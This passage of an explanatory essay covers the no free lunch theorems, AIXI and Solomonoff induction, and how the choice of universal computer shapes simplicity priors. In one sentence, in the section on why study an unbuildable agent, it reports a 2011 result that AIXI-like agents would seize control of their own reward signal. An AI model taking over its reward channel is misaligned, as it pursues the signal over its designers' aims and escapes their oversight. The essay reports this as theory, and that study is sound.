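Real classes of problems are not like sets drawn at random, which limits how much this count matters. Igel and Toussaint consider the possibility that the few closed sets are the important ones, and respond with an argument about neighbouring inputs. Suppose we want to find the warmest point along a road where the temperature varies by twenty degrees overall but never changes by more than two degrees from one kilometre to the next. Some rearrangement of the readings would put the warmest kilometre next to the coldest and break the two-degree limit, so the set of possible temperature profiles is not closed. The same reasoning applies to any limit on steepness that is below the full range of the values, and to any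 limit on the number of local minima (points lower than all their neighbours) that is below the largest number possible.

This is stronger evidence than the count, because people often know something of this kind about their problems. According to *Beyond No Free Lunch*, many researchers have concluded that the theorems have little practical importance because closed sets are rare in realistic settings.

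Some problems may also be more likely than others. Igel and Toussaint proved that all methods still tie if and only if any two functions that are rearrangements of each other have the same probability. Suppose that in the three-input example each function with a single 1 has probability 0.2 and each of the other four has probability 0.1. Every method then needs 1.7 tries on average, even though the distribution isn't uniform. If 1,0,0 instead has probability 0.4 and the other two single-1 functions have probability 0.1 each, the order A, B, C needs 1.4 tries on average and the order C, B, A needs 2.

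If we drew the probabilities at random, the chance of meeting this condition exactly would be zero. But a tiny departure from the condition breaks the tie while giving the better method only a tiny advantage. Igel and Toussaint claim only that a "Free Appetizer" is possible. The huge reductions in work for convex functions and XOR constraints come from much stronger structure than is needed to break the tie.

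### From "no free lunch" to "no general method"

Some people have concluded from these theorems that a fully general intelligence is impossible, and the AI researchers François Chollet and Yann LeCun have both used them in arguments about general intelligence. The reasoning is roughly that no method does better than random search on average over all problems, and a general method is a method for all problems, so a general method does no better than random search.

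The last step doesn't follow unless the problems the method will face are spread evenly over all possible functions, or at least over the rearrangements of each function. Real problems aren't spread this way. In the courier's problem, 190 distances determine the length of every route, and swapping two neighbouring stops changes only a few legs. Nearly all the functions in the uniform average give each route a length unrelated to the others.

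Unlike the functions in ordinary problems, almost every function in the uniform average is noise. We can see this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a function. Consider the functions that give a 0 or a 1 to each string of 30 bits. Writing out the values of one of them takes about 134 megabytes. There are far fewer programs of up to 100 megabytes than there are functions, so the chance that any such program produces a randomly chosen function is less than one in a number with 80 million digits. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the uniform distribution has no good motivation and amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

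If the theorem were a reason to give up on general methods, it would also be a reason to give up on specialised ones, because it applies to both. A black-box method that experts tuned for courier routes does no better than random search when averaged over all functions. The theorem doesn't support the claim that specialists are better than generalists on the problems people care about.

AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI safety, gives a common reply to the inference. An artificial general intelligence only has to perform well in our universe, whose laws provide a lot of structure, and it doesn't matter if the system does badly in universes without that structure. This is right as far as it goes, but Wolpert would say that it leaves out a step. He uses the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing methods and does not put it forward as a description of the world. If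 *P*(*f*) is the probability of meeting the function *f*, then

average score of method *a* = Σ_*f* *P*(*f*) × (score of *a* on *f*)

A method does well if it scores high on the functions that are likely under the distribution *P*. Wolpert calls such a method "aligned" with *P*. Knowing that *P* isn't uniform doesn't tell us which methods are aligned with it, and Wolpert proves that all methods tie again if we average over every possible *P*. So a general method can beat random search because the universe has structure, but only if the method's assumptions suit that structure.

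Wolpert and Macready wrote that structure can justify choosing a method only if it is "known and reflected directly in the choice of algorithm". They were describing what it takes to justify a method in advance, and a method can succeed without such a justification. Their remark therefore does not establish premise 3, that a method cannot exploit structure its makers did not build in without using too much computation. The structure its makers do build in can also be very broad. Hill-climbing assumes only that similar settings give similar outputs, which is true of many unrelated problems, and it finds the slope of each one as it runs. The theorems also ignore computing time, so they cannot show that discovering a problem's structure takes too much computation.

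The theorems support premise 1 in the black-box setting. If no structure favours one untried input over another, no method can beat random search, however much it computes between queries.

They also prove that every learner that uses only data has an inductive bias. If it didn't favour some of the functions that fit the data over others, it would have no reason to predict one value rather than another at a new input. Toussaint tells his students to "fight back" when a speaker claims to make no assumptions. He adds that there is no artificial general intelligence if "general" means making no assumptions, and he asks what researchers such as Hutter assume. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, propose a universal preference for simplicity, which Wolpert regards as just another prior. A learner that takes its bias from past problems still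 needs assumptions, because Ebtekar and colleagues prove a no free lunch theorem for that case too.

AIXI's prior already raised a doubt about premise 2. The theorems extend that doubt to every universal method that predicts better than chance.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe how a method can be general without one fixed bias. Many standard learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, meaning a family of hypotheses that the user chooses. For example, the user of a curve-fitting routine decides whether the curves should be straight lines or cubics. Learning theory can prove that picking the best-fitting curve is better than deliberately picking the worst, judged by how well each procedure does relative to the chosen family. The theorems don't rule this out. The routine is general only because its users supply an assumption for each problem, so it has not found the structure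 by itself.

### Worst cases and brute force

AI safety researcher David Dalrymple drew a different lesson from the theorems in a comment on the essay *worst case thinking in ai alignment*. He argued that they imply the relevant problems are trivially easy under worst-case assumptions, because brute force is already optimal by that standard. To make progress, he wrote, "we have to step up to average-case evaluation, which is harder."

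For example, a thief might try to open a combination lock that has 10,000 possible codes and gives no clues to the right one. Whatever order the thief chooses, the right code may come last, so every method that never repeats a code needs 10,000 tries in the worst case. No method therefore has a better worst case than counting up from 0000. Nesterov's evenly spaced grid was optimal in the same sense.

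Another commenter objected that people want an acceptable solution, and that the best worst-case solution is usually unacceptably bad. The person who replied agreed, and said that finding the method with the best worst case is usually easier than finding the one with the best average. But guaranteeing an acceptable result in the worst case is harder than achieving one on average, and in machine learning it is typically impossible. For example, trying every code in order on a silent ten-wheel lock is optimal in the worst case but can still take centuries.

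Dalrymple's point also depends on how wide the class of problems is. For convex functions, brute force is far from optimal even in the worst case, because the centre-of-gravity method does much better. Worst-case optimality is trivial only when the class has too little structure for any method to use.

A third commenter suggested judging a learner by its regret, or how much worse it does than the best of a given set of rivals. Nobody can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but low regret is a sensible goal even then. Using regret doesn't require specifying how likely each problem is, though someone still has to choose the rivals. Dalrymple's average-case evaluation does require a distribution over problems, and the no free lunch theorems don't determine which one to use.

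## AIXI, a single rule for every computable environment

AIXI has a built-in probability distribution over problems, a prior that favours short programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under that distribution. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) builds the agent in stages, starting with a fully known environment and ending with a completely unknown one.

### Planning in a known environment

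In each cycle, the agent sends an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) give the example of a game with two 50-cent coins. In each cycle the player guesses whether the coins will show zero, one or two heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins the player should always guess one head, which comes up half the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up 64% of the time, so the player should guess two.

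Many kinds of problem fit this pattern. In chess, the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move. In black-box optimisation, the actions are the inputs the solver tries and the observations are the function's values at those inputs.

If an agent knows exactly how the environment will respond to every action, and the numbers of actions and cycles are finite, it can evaluate every possible sequence of actions and choose the best. Hutter considers the problem trivial once the environment is assumed to be known.

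The agent has to look beyond the next reward. In Legg and Hutter's example of a playground slide, resting at the bottom gives a small reward in each cycle. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down in the next cycle gives a much larger one. Over two cycles, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that maximised only its next reward would never climb.

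If the environment is partly random and its probabilities are known, the agent plans backwards. It works out the best last action for every way the earlier cycles could go. It then averages over the percepts that might come before that action, works out the best second-to-last action, and continues until it reaches the present.

### A weight for every program

AIXI isn't given the true probabilities, so Hutter replaces them with the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. Each possible environment is a program *q* that reads the agent's actions and outputs percepts. A program ℓ(*q*) bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A 10-bit program, for example, has weight 1/1,024. No complete program is the beginning of another, so the weights can't add up to more than 1.

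*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) traces this design to two old principles. Epicurus taught that we should keep every explanation that fits the facts, and Ockham taught that we should choose the simplest. The universal prior keeps every program that fits the facts but gives more weight to shorter ones.

Each program makes definite predictions, so AIXI discards those that don't reproduce the percepts so far. The others keep their relative weights. This is Bayesian updating for hypotheses that give every percept a probability of 0 or 1. AIXI handles random environments the same way, because each is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones. For example, ten tosses of a fair coin are equivalent to an even mixture of 1,024 programs, each with its own fixed list of results.

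Hutter writes the whole agent in one line:

*a*ₖ = argmax_*a*ₖ Σ_*o*ₖ*r*ₖ … max_*a*ₘ Σ_*o*ₘ*r*ₘ [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ_*q* 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

The last sum covers every program *q* for which *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ, that is, every program that outputs exactly this sequence of percepts when given this sequence of actions.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *k* | the current cycle |
| *m* | the last cycle of the agent's life |
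| *a*ₖ, *o*ₖ, *r*ₖ | the action, observation and reward in cycle *k* |
| *U* | the universal computer that runs the programs |
| *q*, ℓ(*q*) | a program that might be the environment, and its length in bits |
| Σ | add up over all the possibilities |
| max | the highest value that any action gives |
| argmax | the action that gives the highest value |

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum is the total weight of the programs that fit both the past and one possible future. AIXI multiplies this weight by the total reward in that future and adds up the results over the percepts that might arrive in the last cycle. It then finds the best last action, and repeats the sum and the choice for each earlier cycle back to cycle *k*. The maxima and sums alternate because the agent will see each percept before it chooses the next action. Dividing by the total weight of the programs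 that fit the past would turn the weights into probabilities, but it would not change which action is best.

### An example with two programs

Suppose an agent has two buttons and runs for two cycles, and only two programs could be its environment. In the first program, 10 bits long, the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. In the second, 13 bits long, the right button gives a reward of 1 and the left gives nothing. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the shorter program.

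If the agent starts with the left button, it has an 8/9 chance of earning 1 in both cycles. It has a 1/9 chance of earning nothing at first, switching, and earning 1 in the second cycle. The average total is 17/9, or about 1.9. Starting with the right button gives an average total of 10/9, or about 1.1, so the agent presses left.

The button gives no reward. The 10-bit program predicted a reward of 1, so the agent discards it, and the 13-bit program now has all the weight. In the second cycle the agent presses right. The full AIXI would be less certain, because infinitely many longer programs would still fit the observations. In one of them, the left button gives a reward in every cycle except the first.

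The same equation also determines when the agent explores. Suppose instead that the right button always gives a reward of 0.4, while the left button gives 0 in the 10-bit program and 1 in the 13-bit one. With five cycles or fewer to live, the agent never presses left, because the likely loss outweighs the possible gain. With six or more, it presses left at once, because it would have time to collect enough reward if the 13-bit program turned out to be true. AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be useful. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, point out that it therefore needs no separate bonus for novelty.

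### What has been proved

The clearest results are about prediction. Solomonoff induction uses the universal prior to predict a sequence without taking any actions. Suppose a 100-bit program generates an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and the predictor always guesses the bit with more weight. Every wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−100), the weight of the true program, which is never eliminated. The predictor can therefore make at most 100 mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give the general bound of at most K(*x*) mistakes on a sequence *x*.

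In 1978 Solomonoff proved a similar bound for random environments. If μ is the true environment and M is the universal predictor, then

Σ_*t* E[ Σ_*x* (M(*x* | past) − μ(*x* | past))² ] < K(μ) ln 2 + constant

Here *t* runs over all time steps, *x* runs over the possible next symbols, and E is the average over the pasts that μ might produce. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that the bound holds for any computable environment. If the environment has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total squared error is below about 693 plus the constant. Because this finite total covers infinitely many predictions, the errors must shrink towards zero.

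*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies the method for long sequences of low complexity. The result guarantees little for short sequences. If the shortest program for a sequence is longer than the sequence itself, the bound allows a mistake at every step.

The results about action are weaker. The best-known one concerns the Legg–Hutter measure, which scores a policy π, meaning a rule that picks an action for every possible history:

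Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that π receives in environment μ. The sum covers all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. It weights each environment based on its shortest program, whereas the AIXI equation adds up the weights of all the programs that fit. According to *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), the two weightings agree up to a constant factor in sequence prediction.

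Legg and Hutter compare some agents by this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, scores very low because it only plays chess, and one complex game has little weight. A simple agent that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit basic regularities in many environments. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well a human would score, because much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

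AIXI has the highest possible score because it is defined as the policy that maximises such a weighted sum. Its score therefore doesn't show whether the measure captures what people want from a general problem solver.

AIXI also doesn't earn the most reward in every environment. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player keeps the note after a yes and loses it after a no, so any sensible player has learned to say yes by the thirteenth note. At that note, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

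Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that ignores everything it observes. For any policy and any rival that acts differently, some computable environment rewards the policy's choices and punishes the rival's, so no rival can do at least as well everywhere.

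### What AIXI cannot do

No computer can run AIXI exactly. Checking whether a program fits the history requires its output, but some programs run forever without producing the next percept, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. Hutter describes AIXI as limit-computable, which means a computer can produce a series of guesses at the right action that eventually settles on it, but in general nobody can tell when the guesses have settled.

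Planning would be infeasible even if someone supplied the weights. With ten actions, ten percepts and twenty cycles, AIXI would have to consider 10⁴⁰ possible futures, the same number Minsky estimated for checkers. Hutter's computable version, AIXI*tl*, limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, but is still far too slow to use.

A close approximation may also lose the guarantees. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a predictor can be almost identical to Solomonoff's on average and still have a total squared error that grows exponentially with the environment's complexity. The predictor in the proof differs from Solomonoff's only after histories that are very unlikely under the universal prior. Suppose these histories have a probability of one in a million and the two predictors differ on 1,000 predictions. The average divergence between them is then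 at most 0.001. But if the true environment always produces those histories, each of the 1,000 predictions adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of 500.

AIXI can also explore too little. In the example where the right button always gives a reward of 0.4, suppose there is a third program, also 10 bits long, in which pressing left ends all rewards forever. The right button gives the same reward in all three programs, so pressing it never reveals which is true. Pressing left might gain the agent 0.6 per cycle, but it is eight times as likely to lose the agent 0.4 per cycle. The agent therefore presses right for its whole life, however long, even if the left button would have given a reward of 1 every time.

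Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI does not become optimal in all computable environments, even in the long run. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not generally of those it avoids. How badly AIXI performs as a result depends on the choice of universal computer, because that choice determines which programs are short.

No agent, including AIXI, can become optimal in the strictest sense in every computable environment. BayesExp, an agent that adds periods of deliberate exploration, meets a weaker standard, under which its average shortfall must disappear over time. But Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp must take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can even meet the weaker standard by falling into a trap, because once it is stuck there, the little reward it can still get counts as optimal.

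AIXI is also separate from the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares it to a man playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller, can hold every possible game in his mind, and never has to think about himself. The paper calls such agents dualistic. Real agents are smaller than their environments and made of the same material, so they can't store a complete model of the world. AIXI considers only computable environments and is itself incomputable, so none of its hypotheses can contain an exact copy of it. For the same reason, if two AIXI agents met, they could not model each other correctly.

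*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that treat themselves as part of the universe and predict their own actions as well as their percepts. When two identical agents play a game in which each would gain by betraying the other, an AIXI-style agent treats its choice as separate from its twin's. The new agents treat their choice as evidence about what the twin will do, and can cooperate. This repairs the gap in the theory, but the agents are still idealised.

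### Premise 2 and the charge of brute force

Premise 2, read literally, is true of AIXI, which Hutter describes as "born" with essentially no knowledge about our world. A robot controlled by AIXI would have to learn to see, speak and move, and would run out of battery without a teacher to guide it at first. AIXI is not designed around any particular problem's structure, but it does use structure when it runs, because it weighs every computable regularity against the data.

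AIXI would probably open the ten-wheel combination lock whose wheels click at the correct digits in about as many tries as a locksmith. It starts without knowing what a click means, but a short program can describe a lock whose code consists of the clicking digits, and testing that idea takes a single try. Unlike the locksmith, AIXI would need unlimited computation between tries. So for AIXI, "at acceptable cost" in premise 3 has to refer mainly to computation. AIXI needs few observations compared with other general methods, and Solomonoff's bound limits how many prediction errors it makes while it learns.

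In an online forum debate about whether AIXI is just brute force, one critic said that AIXI*tl* is, and that the proof of its optimality is close to a tautology. On the critic's reading, the proof assumes that every candidate solution is equally likely and that the solver learns nothing from failed tries, which leaves brute force as the only method. The critic argued that real problems contain plenty of information, so an agent programmed with some knowledge of physics would easily do better.

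A defender replied that AIXI specifies no algorithm, so it can't be a brute-force one. The critic answered that Solomonoff induction lists every possible program and checks it against the data, which is what computer scientists mean by brute force. Another commenter said this was true only in the trivial sense that all search is brute force. In a separate discussion, someone complained that approximations to AIXI look like exponential search, and someone else asked why he expected anything else. Some problems need that much work or more, and a universal solver has to handle them too.

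The two sides were talking about different searches. AIXI's actions are not a brute-force search, since each percept changes what it does next. The critic was also wrong about the assumption, because the universal prior is far from uniform. The no free lunch theorems show that an agent with a uniform prior over all functions could learn nothing. But the obvious way to calculate AIXI's choice is to go through the programs one by one, which is brute force. The defender was right that the equation doesn't require this procedure, but he didn't offer a faster one.

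The critic is partly right about built-in knowledge, since an agent that knows some physics starts with an advantage. For prediction, Solomonoff's bound limits that advantage, because it caps how far the universal predictor can fall behind one that knows the true environment from the start. The bound doesn't limit how much computing time the knowledge saves, and those savings were enormous for convex functions and XOR constraints.

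### Why study an agent that nobody can build?

Unbounded analysis means asking what a solution would be with unlimited computing power, before asking how to approximate it. Hutter argues that such power would make chess trivial, but not artificial intelligence. We can already define perfect play in chess, and a complete search would find it. Driving a car or surviving in nature would remain difficult, because nobody has defined those problems precisely. He offers AIXI as a possible definition of the problem AI researchers are trying to solve.

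Defenders of this approach add that someone who can't solve a problem with unlimited computing can't solve it with less. A precise model also lets researchers prove results about how such agents would behave. In 2011, for example, Mark Ring and Orseau showed that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would take control of their own reward signal if they could, much as laboratory rats keep pressing a lever that stimulates their brains.

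Critics reply that an infinite system is not a simple version of a finite one. The best working AI systems are not cut-down versions of AIXI, and the approximations of AIXI that computers can run are weak. One commenter agreed that every working system approximates AIXI in some sense, but thought that saying so was no more useful than calling a hot-air balloon an early step towards a Moon landing.

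Most of this complaint is fair, and Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, accept much of it. They write that universal AI theory is arguably not the main driver of modern AI, and they compare it to thermodynamics, from which an engineer can't immediately work out how to build a modern engine. They also say that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. In their account, breakthroughs come from more efficient search, which relies on better priors, heuristics and simplified models. This agrees with premise 1.

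In their report, Genewein and colleagues use AIXI mainly as the upper end of a scale of intelligence. They place artificial general intelligence lower, at roughly the level of a median human. Superintelligence is between the two and would outperform large groups of experts in almost every field. Such systems could approach AIXI but never reach it. The researchers use the Legg–Hutter measure to say what "more general" means as the set of tasks grows, not to score real systems.

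AIXI is a learning method, so it is fair to compare it with a language model's architecture and training procedure. Comparing it with a trained model is fair only if AIXI receives the same training data. A more specialised method may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but AIXI eventually overtakes it as the tests cover more of the computable tasks. This makes the trade-off between specialists and generalists precise, but it ignores how much computation each method needs.

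The report also suggests that training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as a limited approximation of universal prediction, and that adding search and planning would bring the system closer to AIXI's design. Genewein and colleagues think this is some reason to expect current methods to go far, but they say the arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. They also acknowledge the more basic objection that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in ours.

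## Whether a preference for simplicity is itself an assumption

The no free lunch theorems don't apply to AIXI because its prior isn't uniform. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the sky has been blue for a thousand years. Under the universal prior, it will probably be blue again tomorrow, because a program that always outputs "blue" is very short.

A preference for simplicity is an assumption, but Lattimore and Hutter argue that it is unusually broad. It favours structured problems over random ones without favouring any one class of structure. A prior that allowed only convex functions would be useless for XOR constraints, whereas the universal prior gives some weight to both kinds of problem.

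Lattimore and Hutter prove that some learners beat chance under the simplicity prior. The learner in their proof has seen the labels, each 0 or 1, of all but a few inputs. If every label so far is 1, it predicts 1 for the rest. The prior gives the function that is 1 everywhere a weight that doesn't shrink as the number of inputs grows, so the learner's average error rate falls below one half. They call the result "extremely weak" because the error rate may be only slightly below one half.

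A preference for simplicity can also mislead a learner that sees unrepresentative examples. Suppose the inputs are the sixteen strings of four bits, and the label is the first bit. A learner that has seen labels only for the eight strings starting with 0 will probably settle on the rule "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. If coin tosses instead determine which labels it sees, the simplest rule that fits is very likely the right one.

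### Simple functions that are hard to search

In optimisation the gain is even more limited. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, give each function *f* from a set of inputs *X* to a set of values *Y* the probability

m(*f*) = *c* · 2^(−K(*f* | *X*, *Y*))

Here K(*f* | *X*, *Y*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *f* when given *X* and *Y*, and *c* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

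The earlier problem with a single winning string is a needle-in-a-haystack function, which is 1 at one input and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first input, a short program can describe the function however many inputs there are. But there are too few short programs to describe every position. With 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, at least one position needs a program of 99 bits or more. The function with its 1 at that position is a rearrangement of the function with its 1 at the first input, but a preference for simplicity gives them different probabilities. Igel and Toussaint's condition for a tie therefore fails, and some search methods beat others.

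The same functions limit how large the advantage can be. A program for any of them needs some fixed instructions, say *d* bits long, and about log₂|*X*| bits to give the position of the 1. Each function therefore has a probability of at least about 2^(−*d*)/|*X*|. There are |*X*| of them, so together they have a probability of at least about 2^(−*d*), however large the search space is. Finding the 1 takes (|*X*| + 1)/2 tries on average if every position is equally likely. The expected number of tries over all functions is therefore at least about

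2^(−*d*) · (|*X*| + 1)/2

The average number of tries grows in proportion to the number of inputs, whatever method the solver uses. If *d* is 20 and the inputs are strings of 100 bits, needle functions might make up only a millionth of the total probability. They would still bring the average to at least 6 × 10²³ tries, which would take about 19 million years at a billion tries a second.

Everitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because the constant that multiplies |*X*| may be tiny. They also prove a version for every computable search method, in which the constant depends on the method's length. If the method is short, a short program can run it on every possible function and output the one on which the method does worst, so every simple method has a fairly simple worst case. For a method 100 bits long, the constant is of the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so with 2¹⁰⁰ inputs the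 bound guarantees only that the method needs at least about one try.

Needle functions are simple, but they lack the kind of structure that helps a search, because a failed try rules out one input and gives no other clue to where the 1 is. A predictor guessing the values one by one could predict 0 every time and be wrong only once, but that mistake would be at the one input a solver needs to find. Everitt and colleagues conclude that Kolmogorov complexity alone cannot measure how hard a function is to optimise. This supports premise 1, since even an ideal preference for simplicity can't make a search efficient when the problem has no structure to exploit.

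### The choice of universal computer

Simplicity also depends on the computer that runs the programs, though only up to a constant *c*, roughly the length of a translating program. This is the invariance theorem. For any two universal computers *U* and *V* and every object *x*,

|K_*U*(*x*) − K_*V*(*x*)| ≤ *c*

A difference of *c* bits can still change an object's weight by a factor of 2ᶜ, which is about 10³⁰ when *c* is 100. Even a few bits can change what AIXI does. The agent with two buttons pressed left first because one program was 10 bits long and the other was 13. On a computer where those lengths were reversed, it would press right first.

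Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that it matters whether we choose the computers or the sequence first when we compare measures of complexity. If we fix two computers and then look at longer and longer sequences, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks to zero. But for any fixed sequence, we can find two computers that give it complexities as far apart as we like.

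For example, printing the results of a thousand coin tosses would normally need a program of about a thousand bits. An engineer could build a computer that prints these results whenever its program starts with 1. If the program starts with 0, the computer ignores that bit and runs the rest as an ordinary universal computer would. This machine is still universal, and every other program is only one bit longer, but the results of the thousand tosses now have a complexity of one bit.

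Somebody could hide the rules of chess or the code of a particular lock in the same way. The AIXI equation would look the same, but the agent would start out specialized for that problem. So premise 2, that a universal method has no problem-specific structure built in, holds for AIXI only if nobody has put such knowledge into the computer. Leike and Hutter wrote in 2015 that researchers had tried to identify a natural universal computer but were not close to an answer.

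For prediction, the choice of computer matters less as the data grow. Suppose a sequence has a complexity of 100 bits on one computer and 1,100 on another. By Solomonoff's bound, the predictor based on the second computer may make up to 1,000 more mistakes. Over a million predictions, that is at most one extra mistake per thousand on average, but over 500 predictions, the bound allows the second predictor to be wrong every time.

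### How a bad choice can ruin AIXI

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such protection. They take any computable policy π, such as always doing nothing, and construct an environment ν that punishes every departure from it. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces the same percepts as the ordinary universal mixture ξ, the weighted combination of all the environments. After the first departure, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

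ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

for some small number ε. They call the prior behind it dogmatic. It still counts as universal, because every computable environment keeps some weight.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and we scale rewards so that the agent's whole future is worth between 0 and 1. The odds are then 100 to 1 that disobedience ends all rewards. Even if disobedience would otherwise earn the maximum of 1, its expected value is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, so the agent obeys whenever it expects π to earn more than 0.01. While it obeys, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so nothing it sees can change the odds. For example, an AIXI that expects 0.02 from doing nothing will never try an action that would have earned 1.

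With a smaller threshold ε, the agent follows the policy π even when it expects less reward from it. Leike and Hutter prove that for every computable policy there is a universal prior under which AIXI earns, in every environment, almost exactly what that policy earns. If the agent's lifetime is finite, then for every policy there is a choice of universal computer under which AIXI would follow it.

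Leike and Hutter also describe a computer that leaves AIXI with no preferences. Suppose the agent has two actions and lives for *m* cycles. The computer reads *m* extra bits at the start of each program and swaps the two actions in every cycle where the bit is 1. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so every plan has the same expected reward. Leike and Hutter admit that this computer is unnatural. It has no programs of *m* bits or fewer, and a longer lifetime would require a redesign.

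The Legg–Hutter score doesn't give us a neutral way to reject these bad agents, because it also depends on the choice of computer. An AIXI built on one computer can score close to the lowest possible value on a measure based on another. On some measures, an agent that does nothing scores close to the highest possible value. Pareto optimality can't rule out bad agents either, because every policy is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory" that depends on the choice of computer.

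The results for these contrived computers show that nobody can prove AIXI behaves well on all computers, but they don't show that it would behave badly on an ordinary one. A predictor receives the correct next symbol whatever it guessed, so the data can correct a bad prior. AIXI observes only the results of the actions it takes, and a bad prior can stop it from ever taking the informative ones. Leike and Hutter suggest adding exploration, but this has the dangers they describe for BayesExp.

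### Why past success can't justify the first bias

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that past success cannot be the starting point for justifying a choice of computer, or of any other inductive bias, because the no free lunch theorem applies again to learning across problems.

For example, consider problems with two inputs and two possible values, so that each problem's solution is one of four functions. A learner will face four problems and has already seen the complete solutions to two. There are 16 ways the last two could turn out, and each of the four functions is the third solution in exactly four of them. If all 16 are equally likely, the learner's experience says nothing about the next problem. In general, if the functions have *n* inputs and *k* values, and the learner has seen *m* of *N* problems, then

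*k*^((*N*−*m*)*n*)

continuations fit its experience, and they divide evenly among the *kⁿ* possible solutions to the next problem.

The proof assigns each function a number. A series of problems is then also a function, which takes a problem's position in the series and returns the number assigned to the function that solves it. Predicting the next solution means predicting an unseen value of this function, so the original counting argument applies.

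Evolution doesn't avoid this problem. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that maps every whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day brings a new number, and only the creatures whose function returns that number survive. If the first generation contains every possible function in equal proportion, creatures that survive the first three days still have only a 1 in 19 chance of surviving the fourth. They do better only if the initial population already contained more creatures with simple functions. Ebtekar and colleagues think this is realistic, because simple arrangements of molecules arise more often than complicated ones.

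*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proposes a method for learning which universal computer to use. The method gives each computer an initial weight and multiplies it by the probability the computer assigned to the data. If two computers start with equal weights, and they assign probabilities of 1/10 and 1/1,000 to the first dataset, the first computer's weight becomes 100 times the second's. Young proves that the average excess error disappears as the learner sees more data. But he also proves that any such mixture is equivalent to ordinary Solomonoff induction on a single universal computer. The initial weights are therefore another choice that the data can't justify.

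### Simple for whom?

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving up the search for an absolute notion of simplicity. They measure a program's length relative to the learner's "information vantage point", which is everything the learner can already consult, such as its own code, its files and the internet. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who knows where to find a copy can refer to it by its title. Similarly, if the learner has access to another universal computer that would suit it better, a short reference to that computer is enough.

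They justify this by arguing that a learner only needs to compete with methods it could have used. To make this precise, they measure errors by log loss. A predictor that gave probability *P* to what happened loses log₂(1/*P*) bits. It loses nothing if it was certain and right, 1 bit if it gave a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if it gave 1/8.

Let *q* be everything the learner can consult, and let M^*q* be the universal predictor with access to *q*. Let *p* be the code of a rival predictor, and *x* the data. Writing L for the total loss, Ebtekar and colleagues prove that

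L(M^*q*, *x*) − L(*p*, *x*) ≤ I(*p* : *x* | *q*) + constant

The left side is the universal predictor's regret, or how far it falls behind the rival. The term I(*p* : *x* | *q*) is the number of bits the universal predictor would save on *x* if it were also given the rival's code. The proof uses the fact that a predictor given that code could run it, and so would do almost as well as the rival. The constant depends only on the reference computer. The result requires no assumption about where the data come from.

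Suppose a quizmaster sets the answers to 1,000 true-or-false questions by tossing a coin. The universal predictor loses about 1 bit per question, or 1,000 bits in all. A specialist whose code contained the answers before the quiz began loses nothing. Access to that code would save the universal predictor about 1,000 bits, so the bound allows the specialist to lead by that much.

Suppose a 200-bit program can express the rule that generates the answers. A specialist with this rule built in can outperform the universal predictor by at most about 200 bits, because the rule is the only information the specialist has that the predictor lacks. If the predictor can look the rule up with a 30-bit reference, the advantage falls to at most about 30 bits.

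| What the specialist's code contains | Largest possible lead, apart from the constant |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 coin-toss answers | about 1,000 bits |
| The first 100 coin-toss answers | about 100 bits |
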